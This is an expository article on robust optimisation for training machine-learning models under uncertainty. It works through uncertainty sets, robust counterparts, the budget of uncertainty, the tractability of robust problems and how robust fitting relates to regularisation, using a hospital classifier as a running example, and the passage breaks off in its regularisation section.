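# Training machine-learning models against the worst case: robust optimisation under epistemic uncertainty

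## What it means to fit a model when the data are not known exactly

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for problems in which some of the numbers are uncertain. The analyst specifies the values those numbers might take, rather than one best guess, and looks for the solution with the best worst-case result over those values. The approach grew out of mid-twentieth-century decision theory, and engineers, planners and financial analysts have long used it. In machine learning, it offers a way to train models that still work when a measurement is off or the population changes.

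### A classifier with two features

Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients who probably have diabetes. It has two measurements for each patient, blood glucose ($x_1$) and blood pressure ($x_2$), on scales where most patients fall between 0 and 1. A linear classifier computes a score,

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b,$$

and flags the patient when the score is above zero. The numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are the parameters, and the first two also go by the name of weights. A learned model is this formula with particular parameter values filled in. With $w_1 = 1.4$, $w_2 = 0.8$ and $b = -1$, a patient whose readings are $(0.7,\ 0.2)$ scores $0.98 + 0.16 - 1 = 0.14$. The classifier flags this patient, but only just.

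Finding good parameters requires a loss function, which measures how bad a prediction is. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a patient with diabetes and $-1$ for one without. A common choice is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\ 1 - y\,s(x))$, which is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1 and grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. If the borderline patient does have diabetes, the loss is 0.86.

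Ordinary training chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss on the training data:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(s(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation. The hospital cares about the expected loss over all the patients it might see, but nobody can compute that because nobody knows the distribution those patients come from. The training average is only an estimate of it, so the parameters that minimise the average will normally differ from the ones that minimise the true expected loss (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). Ordinary training also takes the data "as is" (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*), without allowing for the possibility that the recorded values might have been different.

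Some training problems also carry requirements that the solution must meet. Shariatmadar, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An introduction to optimization under uncertainty*, give the general form of such a constrained optimisation problem: minimise an objective $J$ subject to inequalities $g \le 0$ and equalities $h = 0$. For the diabetes classifier one could write

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ w_1^2 + w_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - y_i\,s(x_i) \le 0 \ \text{ for every patient } i.$$

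The problem is to find the smallest weights that put every training patient on the correct side by at least 1. This is the simplest version of the support vector machine. The patients' readings appear in the constraints, so if a reading is wrong, a constraint can hold for the recorded value but fail for the true one. The nominal problem is the version that treats the recorded data as exact.

### Inputs, populations and parameters

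The most familiar worry is error in the inputs. If the glucose meter reads 0.2 too high, the borderline patient's true glucose is 0.5 and the true score is $-0.14$, so a correct reading would have reversed the decision.

Even when every reading is exact, a model can do badly if it is used on data with a different distribution from the training data. Suppose a classifier has an average loss of 0.1 on younger patients and 0.9 on older ones. If nine in ten patients at the hospital that supplied the training data are young, the overall average loss there is 0.18. At a new hospital with equal numbers of young and old patients, it would be 0.50.

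The parameters may also differ from what training found. Nurses who work out the score by hand might round the weights to 1 and 1, and the borderline patient would then score $-0.1$ and go unflagged. A more common source of difference is the choice of training set, since another sample with the same number of patients would have given somewhat different weights.

### Chance and ignorance

The literature on uncertainty draws a different distinction, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process, so more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge and could in principle be reduced with more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can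 settle only the question about the word.

Crespo (2026), in *Robust Design in the Presence of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, builds the distinction into an optimisation problem. Crespo, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, treats an aleatory variable $a$ as a draw from some distribution, possibly an unknown one. An epistemic variable $e$ is a fixed constant whose value nobody knows, and it may lie anywhere in a bounded set $E$. The design $\theta$ then solves

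$$\min_{\theta}\ J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_a\big[r_k(\theta, a, e) > 0\big] \le \alpha_k \ \text{ for all } e \in E \text{ and every } k.$$

Here $r_k \le 0$ means that the design meets requirement $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the largest failure probability the designer will tolerate. In the hospital, $\theta$ would be the classifier's parameters, $a$ the next patient, and $e$ the meter's calibration error, which is constant but known only to lie between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. With a tolerance of 5%, a set of parameters is acceptable only if it misclassifies at most 5% of patients for every calibration error in that range. Testing the meter shrinks $E$ but does not reduce the uncertainty about who the next patient will be.

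Giving $e$ a probability distribution as well, and averaging over it, can hide a high failure rate at a particular hospital. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 1% of patients when the meter reads 0.2 low, 2% when it is accurate and 12% when it reads 0.2 high. With equal weight on the three cases, the average failure rate is 5% and the design passes. But the hospital has only one meter. If that meter reads 0.2 high, 12% of patients get the wrong answer every month, with no accurate readings to offset the errors. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue more generally, for engineering, in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels it may miss the dependence.

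### The trouble with "reducible"

Critics of the distinction question the word "reducible". *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so even that uncertainty is arguably reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example from classification. Two classes may overlap when only one feature is measured, and more data on that feature will not separate them. Adding a second feature may separate them completely, which removes uncertainty that had looked aleatoric.

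The choice of model causes a similar problem. If the true boundary between healthy and diabetic patients is curved and the classifier can only draw straight lines, some error will remain no matter how much data it is trained on. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post published by ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, finds that some published definitions would count this error as aleatoric and others as epistemic. It also reports that estimates of the two types of uncertainty, which are meant to be separate, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across all twelve methods tested.

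Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that uncertainty can come entirely from ignorance and still not shrink with more training data. The proof uses two regions and a fair coin, flipped once, whose result is hidden. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. In region 1, where the model must predict, the label equals the result of the flip. However much training data there is, the uncertainty about that label stays at one bit, the most a yes-or-no question allows. None of this uncertainty is randomness, because anyone who knew the result of the flip would know the label, and a single observation from region 1 removes all of it. The result holds exactly only when no training data come from region 1. If even a small share $\eta$ does, more training data shrinks the ignorance towards zero, but the number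 of samples needed grows like $1/\eta$, so the difficulty can remain for a training set of limited size. The same difficulty can arise at a new hospital, since records from the old one may carry no information about what is different at the new one.

The usual reply is to fix the setting first. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that "aleatory" and "epistemic" have a definite meaning once the analyst has specified the features, outcomes, model class and data distribution, although only relative to those choices. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the labels on practical grounds, because within a given model they show where further work could reduce uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, draw a firmer distinction, in which aleatory uncertainty belongs to the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty to the person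 studying it. They warn that mixing the two can bias the analysis.

Young considers one more defence, that "reducible" meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young replies that this abandons the textbook definition, which refers to more training data, and makes reducibility depend on what data one is able to collect. This reply seems right, and it raises a problem for methods whose estimates of epistemic uncertainty are checked by seeing whether they shrink as the training set grows. It matters much less for worst-case fitting, because the analyst has to specify the uncertain quantity and its range anyway, and the resulting guarantee is the same whichever label the quantity is given.

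### Two ways to write down ignorance

The meter's calibration error lies somewhere between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. An analyst can describe this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the possible errors, or with the interval alone.

Bayesians prefer the distribution. They hold that probabilities always express rational degrees of belief, even when a random process causes the uncertainty, a view that *It's all in your head* (2026) states without compromise. Ignorance then needs no separate treatment. The distribution also has a practical advantage, because Bayes' rule gives a standard way to update it when calibration data arrive. Interval models, as Li and colleagues note, have no built-in procedure for learning from new data and do not indicate where in the interval the truth is likely to be.

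Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two examples against using a uniform distribution to represent ignorance. In the first, one coin is known to be fair and nothing is known about the bias of another, so the analyst treats every bias as equally probable. Averaging over the biases gives a probability of one half for heads, the same as for the fair coin, so the prediction no longer distinguishes knowing a lot from knowing nothing. The second example is a cube whose side is between 1 and 2 metres. If all lengths are equally probable, there is a 50% chance that the side is below 1.5 metres, and therefore that the volume is below 3.375 cubic metres. But the volume lies between 1 and 8 cubic metres, and if all volumes are equally probable, the chance that it is below 3.375 is only about 34%. The two distributions disagree even though both were supposed to express the same lack of knowledge. Intervals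 avoid this problem because a side in $[1, 2]$ is equivalent to a volume in $[1, 8]$.

A distribution therefore commits the analyst to a weight for every possibility, including weights for which there is no evidence. A set commits the analyst to a single claim, that the truth lies inside it. If that claim is false, any guarantee built on it lapses. Crespo reports that the final design can be very sensitive to the assumption in both cases, to the distribution in one and to the set in the other, so neither choice gets rid of judgement. (One can also combine the two and use a set of distributions, which the literature calls a credal set when it is closed and convex.)

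### Deciding with only a set

Without probabilities there is no expected loss to minimise, and the analyst needs some other rule for choosing. The statistician Abraham Wald supplied one in 1939. A biography hosted by the University of St Andrews traces the principle of minimising the maximum risk to Wald's first paper on decision theory, while noting some disagreement over how much it owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Let $U$ be the uncertainty set, the set of values the unknown quantity $u$ may take, and let $L(\theta, u)$ be the loss from choosing $\theta$ when the truth is $u$. The minimax rule is

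$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u \in U}\ L(\theta, u).$$

One can read it as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an opponent, knowing the choice, then picks the most damaging value in $U$. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss of $\theta$. Here are two hypothetical classifiers and their average losses under three states of the meter:

| | Reads low | Accurate | Reads high | Worst case |
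|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Classifier B | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Minimax selects B. Anyone who thinks the three states equally probable would choose A, whose average is 0.24 against 0.29 for B, and would switch to B only if they thought the probability that the meter reads high was nearly one half. If such meters are rare, B is a poor choice, but the rule cannot take their rarity into account. Robust optimisation is essentially Wald's rule applied to optimisation problems, including their constraints, so it has the same weakness.

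### Neighbouring methods

Stochastic optimisation averages over the same uncertain quantities. It minimises $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta, u)]$, where $u$ follows a distribution that the analyst knows at least in part. Anderson and colleagues describe it as generally less conservative than the worst-case approach, which makes sense because it can discount improbable bad outcomes. Ordinary training is similar but uses the training sample in place of the distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation lies between the stochastic and worst-case approaches. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains, it keeps the expected value but takes it under the worst distribution in a given set.

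Robust statistics is easily confused with robust optimisation because of its name, but it treats extreme values in nearly the opposite way. It studies how estimators behave when some of the data are contaminated. In Peter Huber's model from the 1960s, observations come from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary contaminating one. For example, the glucose readings 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 52, the last with a misplaced decimal point, have a mean of 14.5 and a median of 5.2. A robust statistician would prefer the median because the faulty value barely affects it. A worst-case method that treated 52 as a real possibility would instead prepare for it.

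Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference between the two fields to timing. In robust statistics, the data are contaminated before the decision, so the statistician can try to undo the contamination by looking for a plausible clean distribution that the model fits well. This leads to a minimisation inside a minimisation. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against a change that comes after the decision, when it is too late to correct anything, so it has a maximisation inside a minimisation.

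By this test, the faulty glucose meter could call for either treatment. If it spoiled some of the training records and the hospital has since replaced it, it makes sense to repair the records, but if the hospital keeps using it, the classifier must be robust to its errors on future patients. Both problems can also occur together, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) models a case where the training data are contaminated first and the population shifts afterwards.

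## Uncertainty sets and the robust counterpart

The uncertainty set $U$ for the glucose meter's calibration error is an interval. When several readings can be wrong at once, the set is a region in several dimensions, and its shape matters as well as its size.

The robust counterpart is the nominal problem rewritten so that its constraints hold for every member of $U$. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski define it for linear programs, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. They were concerned with constraints that must never be violated. For example, a chemical plant cannot use more of an ingredient than the previous stage produced, even when that stage's yield is uncertain.

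### From a worst case to a list of constraints

The minimax rule has a maximum inside a minimum, a form that standard solvers do not accept. An extra variable $t$ removes the inner maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u \in U}\ L(\theta, u) \;=\; \min_{\theta,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, u) \le t \ \text{ for all } u \in U.$$

For a fixed $\theta$, the smallest $t$ that satisfies every constraint is the largest loss, so the two problems have the same solution. In the earlier table, the smallest $t$ is 0.50 for classifier A and 0.30 for classifier B. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to define a robust decision as one whose loss is at most a tolerable level $t$ for every member of the set. Rewriting the problem this way also moves all the uncertainty from the objective into the constraints, so the theory only has to cover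 uncertain constraints.

The three meter states in that table give three constraints. An interval contains infinitely many calibration errors, each of which adds a constraint, so no computer can check the constraints one at a time.

The robust counterpart ignores any link between constraints, because each constraint has to hold for every member of the uncertainty set regardless of the others. Suppose a faulty meter shifts every patient's glucose reading by the same amount. If the training problem requires every patient to be on the correct side of the decision boundary by at least 1, its robust counterpart is the same as if each patient's reading could have a different error.

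Ignoring such links can make a solvable problem unsolvable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a small example with two uncertain coefficients, in different constraints, that always add up to 2. At least one is therefore always 1 or more, which guarantees a solution. The robust counterpart has no solution, because in effect it lets both coefficients fall to one half together. They also prove that when the uncertainty in each constraint is separate and all feasible solutions lie in a bounded region, the robust optimum is no worse than the optimum for the least favourable data.

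### Reducing the list to one constraint

For a linear score, a short calculation replaces the infinite list with a single constraint. Take a patient with recorded readings $x$ and label $y$, and let the true readings be $x + \delta$. A norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the error, and the radius $\rho$ is the largest size in the set. The patient must be on the correct side by at least 1 for every such error:

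$$y\big(w^\top (x+\delta) + b\big) \ge 1 \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| \le \rho.$$

Because the score is linear, the error contributes a term of its own:

$$y\,s(x) + y\,w^\top\delta \ge 1 \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| \le \rho.$$

The first term does not depend on $\delta$, so the inequality holds for all errors exactly when it holds for the error that makes $y\,w^\top\delta$ smallest. Whenever the set contains $\delta$ it also contains $-\delta$, so for either label this smallest value is minus the largest value of $w^\top\delta$. Multiplying an error by $\rho$ multiplies its effect by $\rho$, which gives

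$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} w^\top \delta \;=\; \rho \max_{\|v\| \le 1} w^\top v \;=\; \rho\,\|w\|_*.$$

The quantity $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, the most that an error of size one can change the score. The infinite list has become

$$y\,s(x) - \rho\,\|w\|_* \ge 1.$$

The dual norm depends on how one measures errors. If the limit is on the largest error in any single reading, the set is a box. The worst error pushes every reading as far as allowed in its most harmful direction, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, $\sum_j |w_j|$. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the set is a ball. The worst error is parallel to the weight vector by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the dual norm is the Euclidean length of that vector. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute errors, the worst case puts all the error on the reading with the largest absolute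 weight, and the dual norm is $\max_j |w_j|$.

The hinge loss never increases as $y\,s(x)$ rises, so the same step gives its worst case, $\max(0,\ 1 - y\,s(x) + \rho\|w\|_*)$. The term $\rho\|w\|_*$ resembles a penalty on large weights, and the next section examines this resemblance. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) reports a more general theorem that gives a dual-norm constraint for any norm, including norms that link errors in different coefficients.

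### One patient, three sets

Suppose a classifier has weights 2 and $-1$ and no constant term, and a patient with diabetes has readings $(1,\ 0.5)$. The score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, above the required margin of 1. When the readings are uncertain, the worst-case score depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

| Uncertainty set | Most harmful error | Lowest score | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box: each reading off by up to 0.2 | $(-0.2,\ 0.2)$ | $1.5 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.9$ | fails |
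| Ball: error of Euclidean length up to 0.2 | about $(-0.18,\ 0.09)$ | $1.5 - 0.2 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 1.05$ | holds |
| Budget: only one reading off, by up to 0.2 | $(-0.2,\ 0)$ | $1.5 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.1$ | holds |

The box contains the ball, which contains the budget set. The patient passes under the two smaller sets only because they leave out the case where both readings are off by 0.2 in the harmful direction. If that can happen, the true score can still be 0.9.

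The choice of uncertainty set matters more when there are more features. For 100 features that all have a weight of 1, the worst case lowers the score by $100\rho$ under the box, $10\rho$ under the ball and $\rho$ under a one-feature budget.

### From boxes to ellipsoids

The earliest version of the method was also the most cautious. In *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, Soyster (1973) considered planning problems in which each activity uses uncertain amounts of resources. He let each activity's list of amounts vary within a convex set and required the plan to stay within its resources for every list in the set. In the linear case, this amounts to solving an ordinary linear program with every coefficient at its largest value. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this extremely conservative, since the coefficients of a constraint will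 not usually all take their worst values at once.

Soyster's idea attracted little attention for two decades. In the late 1990s two groups revived it with rounder uncertainty sets. *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (El Ghaoui and Lebret, 1997) showed how to minimise the worst-case residual in linear regression when the data are known only to lie within a bound. The method takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition, a routine matrix operation. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) developed a general theory around ellipsoids, which are balls stretched by different amounts in different directions.

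An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, where every error is at its extreme. These corners are very unlikely if the errors are independent. Suppose a constraint contains 100 uncertain terms, each of which can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. Full protection requires a reserve of $100 \times 0.1 = 10$. But independent errors with mean zero largely cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. The ellipsoidal counterpart uses a reserve of $\Omega$ times that amount, where $\Omega$ is the radius of the ellipsoid, and the probability of violating the constraint is then at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$. With $\Omega = 3$, the reserve is 3 and the bound is about 1.1%.

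Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested the method on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard public collection. Small errors in the data could make the nominal solutions badly infeasible, while the robust solutions had objective values that were almost as good. This is encouraging, but the tests covered planning problems with small errors and do not show how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

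The drawback of the ellipsoid is that it makes the robust counterpart of a linear program nonlinear. The Euclidean norm contains a square root, so the counterpart is a second-order cone program, in which a Euclidean norm must stay below a linear expression. Good solvers exist for such problems, but the problems become much harder to solve when some variables must be integers.

### The budget of uncertainty

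*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, working paper 2001, journal version 2004) proposes a set that is less cautious than the box and keeps the problem linear. Each uncertain coefficient has its own range, but at most $\Gamma$ of them may depart from their nominal values. If $\Gamma$ is not a whole number, one further coefficient may move by the remaining fraction of its range. Setting $\Gamma = 0$ gives the nominal problem, and setting $\Gamma$ to the number of uncertain coefficients gives the full box. The "price of robustness" is how much the objective worsens in return for the protection.

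In the classifier, let reading $j$ be off by up to $d_j$, so that it can lower the score by up to $c_j = d_j|w_j|$. The total harm within the budget is

$$\max_{z}\ \sum_j c_j z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma,\quad 0 \le z_j \le 1,$$

where $z_j$ is the fraction of its range that reading $j$ uses. If $\Gamma$ is a whole number, the maximum simply takes the $\Gamma$ largest values of $c_j$ in full, so allowing fractions does not change the answer.

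Linear programming duality removes this maximum from the constraint. Take any non-negative numbers $\lambda$ and $p_j$ such that $\lambda + p_j \ge c_j$ for every $j$. Then

$$\sum_j c_j z_j \;\le\; \sum_j (\lambda + p_j)\,z_j \;\le\; \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j p_j,$$

because the $z_j$ add up to at most $\Gamma$ and none of them exceeds 1. Every such choice of $\lambda$ and $p_j$ gives an upper bound on the harm, and duality guarantees that the best choice gives the harm exactly. The robust constraint can therefore be written as

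$$y\,s(x) - \Gamma\lambda - \sum_j p_j \ge 1, \qquad \lambda + p_j \ge d_j|w_j|, \qquad \lambda,\ p_j \ge 0.$$

The solver chooses $\lambda$ and $p_j$ along with the weights. It does not have to find the tightest bound first, since any values that satisfy these inequalities guarantee that the patient keeps the required margin. The standard way to keep everything linear is to replace each absolute value $|w_j|$ with a new variable $v_j$ and add the constraint $-v_j \le w_j \le v_j$. For the patient in the table, the possible losses are 0.4 and 0.2. With $\Gamma = 1$, setting $\lambda = 0.4$ and both $p_j$ to zero gives a bound of 0.4 and a lowest score of 1.1, as before.

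The derivation takes the same steps for any uncertainty set with flat sides. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to carry it out for box, budget and general polyhedral sets. For all of these sets, the robust counterpart of a linear program is another linear program.

### How much protection a budget buys

A budget would be hard to defend if it helped only when at most $\Gamma$ coefficients were wrong. In practice, probably all of them are slightly wrong. Bertsimas and Sim prove a guarantee for that case too. Suppose that a constraint has $n$ uncertain coefficients, and that their errors are independent and symmetrically distributed around zero within their ranges. A solution that is robust with budget $\Gamma$ then violates the constraint with probability at most

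$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

For 200 coefficients, this formula requires a budget of 42.9 to keep the probability of a violation below 1%. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound from the binomial distribution, and their table lists a budget of 33.9 for the same case. Protecting against the worst deviations in about a sixth of the coefficients is therefore enough to meet the 1% target.

The required budget grows roughly with the square root of $n$, so the saving is largest when there are many coefficients. The table lists a budget of 105 for 2,000 coefficients, or about 5% of them, but a budget of five for five coefficients. For the two-feature patient with $\Gamma = 1$, the formula gives a bound of 78%, which is too loose to be useful.

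In Section 6 of the paper, Bertsimas and Sim test how much this protection reduces the optimal value of a knapsack problem. The task is to choose the most valuable selection from 200 items of uncertain weight without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. They drew the nominal weights at random from 20 to 29 and the values from 16 to 77, and let each true weight differ from the nominal one by up to 10%. Without protection, the best selection is worth 5,592, but its nominal weight is almost exactly the limit, so with symmetric errors it will be overweight about half the time. A budget of 36.8 cuts the probability of exceeding the limit to at most 0.57% and lowers the value to 5,506, a loss of 1.54%. Protecting against all 200 errors at once lowers the value to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%.

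Most of the protection therefore reduced the objective value by less than a third as much as full protection did. Even full protection reduced it only modestly, because no weight could be off by more than 10%. These figures come from one randomly generated problem.

The result also depends heavily on independence. Suppose someone weighed all 200 items on the same faulty scale and every true weight is 10% above its recorded value. The load chosen with a budget of 36.8 has a nominal weight of more than 3,860, so it would exceed the limit by more than 200, although the stated probability of any excess was 0.57%. A calibration error in a hospital's meter is shared in just this way. (How to derive a budget from data is a further difficulty, and *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes it as largely unsolved after more than twenty years.)

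### Which problems stay tractable

Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis call a problem tractable if one can rewrite it as a problem that a known algorithm solves in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem has no such algorithm unless P equals NP. Making a tractable problem robust can make it NP-hard, depending on both the problem and the uncertainty set.

| Nominal problem | Uncertainty set | Robust counterpart |
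|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Box, budget or other polyhedron | Linear program |
| Linear program | Ellipsoid | Second-order cone program |
| Convex quadratic constraints | One ellipsoid | Semidefinite program (tractable) |
| Convex quadratic constraints | Box, other polyhedron or several intersecting ellipsoids | NP-hard in general |
| Semidefinite program | Ellipsoid or polyhedron | NP-hard in general |
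| Shortest path in a network | Two possible lists of costs | NP-hard |
| Shortest path in a network | Budget on the costs | At most $n+1$ ordinary shortest-path problems |

Whether the robust counterpart can be solved efficiently depends on how hard it is to find the worst member of the uncertainty set for a given solution. In a linear program the uncertain coefficients enter linearly, so the search maximises a linear function over a convex set, which is easy for almost any set one would want to use. Maximising a convex quadratic function over a box is harder. The maximum lies at a corner, and a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002) handle such cases by solving a semidefinite program that approximates the robust counterpart, and they estimate how good the approximation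 is.

Uncertainty sets can also be easier to compute with than probability distributions. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis illustrate this with a portfolio of ten assets and 300 months of past returns. Minimising the probability of a loss exactly for eight target returns took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions with three kinds of uncertainty set took less than ten minutes. On the original returns, the exact solutions had a slightly lower probability of loss than the better robust methods, by at most two or three percentage points. When they perturbed each return by up to 2%, at least one of the robust methods beat the exact solution every time.

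### Why the reduction fails for deep networks

The derivation of the dual-norm constraint depended on splitting the score into a part independent of the error and a part linear in it. A neural network's score cannot be split this way because the network's layers alternate linear maps with a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Even a network with one input and two ReLU units can mislead anyone who treats it as linear. Take the score

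$$f(x) = \max(0,\ x) - 4\max(0,\ x - 1).$$

At $x = 0.9$ the score is 0.9 and its slope is 1, so a linear approximation implies that decreasing $x$ is harmful. For a radius of 0.5, the approximation puts the worst input at 0.4, where the score is 0.4 and still safe. The real worst input is 1.4, where the score is $-0.2$, which reverses the decision.

*Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) identifies two obstacles to deriving robust counterparts for neural networks. The techniques for deriving them need a function that is convex or concave in the uncertain quantity, and a network is neither. The score above, for example, bends upwards at 0 and downwards at 1. The techniques also tend to add variables and constraints for every training example, as the budget did with $\lambda$ and $p_j$, which is impractical when the network and training set are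 large.

Finding the worst input exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) contrasts these with networks with identity activations, for which the problem reduces to a linear program. The problem is harder still when the weights rather than the inputs are uncertain. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that the purely linear networks then lose their advantage. Unknown weights in successive layers multiply one another, and checking the network becomes as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This remains true even when each weight can vary only within a very narrow range.

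*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a trade-off between complete and incomplete verification tools. Complete tools always reach an answer but may have to search exponentially many cases. Incomplete tools solve an easier, relaxed problem and sometimes cannot reach an answer.

Training repeats the worst-case calculation many times, so it usually uses an approximation or bound that takes less computation than the exact answer. Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses duality to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss and trains the network to make that bound small. No error within the radius can raise the loss on an input above its bound, so a low bound guarantees a low worst-case loss. A high bound may mean that the network is vulnerable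 or that the bound is loose.

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues also applied the dual norm to a linear approximation of the network's outputs. On networks trained on 46 small data sets, they compared the resulting estimate with the loss found by a gradient-based search for harmful errors. The estimate was at least as high as the loss from the search 99% of the time when errors were limited to 0.01 per feature, but only 79% of the time when the limit was 1.0.

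## When worst-case fitting equals regularisation

Regularisation adds to the training loss a penalty on the size of the parameters. It is usually used to prevent overfitting, in which a model matches accidents of the training sample and then predicts badly on new data. The two standard forms for linear regression are ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the Lasso, which penalises the sum of their absolute values and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Neither definition involves measurement error, but the worst-case hinge loss in the previous section contained the term $\rho\|w\|_*$, which also grows with the weights. For some losses and uncertainty sets, the robust problem and the regularised problem have the same solutions.

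### The theorem for regression

Suppose the hospital wants to predict a number, such as a patient's glucose level a year from now. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the readings of $N$ training patients, and let $y$ hold their outcomes. The residuals, or prediction errors, are $z = y - Xw$, and least squares chooses the weights $w$ that minimise the Euclidean length of $z$. If the recorded readings contain an unknown matrix of errors $\Delta$, the true readings are $X - \Delta$ and the true residuals are $z + \Delta w$.

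Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, work out how large the residuals can become. They measure the residuals with a norm $g$ and the weights with a norm $h$. The uncertainty set $U$ contains every $\Delta$ for which $g(\Delta u) \le \rho\,h(u)$ for all vectors $u$, so errors in the data can move the predictions by at most $\rho$ times the size of the weights. Their Theorem 1 holds for every $z$ and $w$:

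$$\max_{\Delta \in U}\ g(z + \Delta w) \;=\; g(z) + \rho\,h(w).$$

Half of the proof is the triangle inequality. For any $\Delta$ in the set,

$$g(z + \Delta w) \le g(z) + g(\Delta w) \le g(z) + \rho\,h(w),$$

so no allowed error can exceed the right-hand side. It remains to find an error matrix that reaches it. Take a vector $v$ whose dual norm is 1 and for which $v^\top w = h(w)$, and set

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\rho}{g(z)}\, z v^\top.$$

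Then $\hat\Delta w = \frac{\rho\,h(w)}{g(z)}\,z$, which points in the same direction as $z$, so the two norms add up to $g(z) + \rho\,h(w)$. The matrix $\hat\Delta$ belongs to $U$ because $g(\hat\Delta u) = \rho\,|v^\top u| \le \rho\,h(u)$ for every $u$. If $g(z)$ is zero, any vector of norm 1 can replace $z/g(z)$.

For a numerical case, take two patients with residuals $(3,\ 4)$, weights $(1,\ 2)$ and a radius of 0.1. Measure the residuals by Euclidean length and the weights by the sum of their absolute values, the $\ell_1$ norm. The nominal length is 5, the weights have size 3, and the theorem gives a worst case of $5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 5.3$. Here $v = (1,\ 1)$, and the construction gives

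$$\hat\Delta = \frac{0.1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.06 & 0.06\\ 0.08 & 0.08\end{pmatrix}.$$

The residuals become $(3.18,\ 4.24)$, whose length is 5.3.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that, for this pair of norms, $U$ is the set of error matrices in which every column has a Euclidean length of at most $\rho$. This description does not involve the penalty norm $h$, whose presence in the original definition of $U$ can make the result look circular. Each column holds one feature's errors across all patients, so each feature has its own allowance. In the example, both columns are $(0.06,\ 0.08)$, with length 0.1, equal to the full allowance.

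### The square-root Lasso and the Lasso

Since the identity holds for every $w$, minimising the two sides gives the same weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\Delta \in U} \|y - (X - \Delta)w\|_2 \;=\; \min_w\ \|y - Xw\|_2 + \rho\,\|w\|_1.$$

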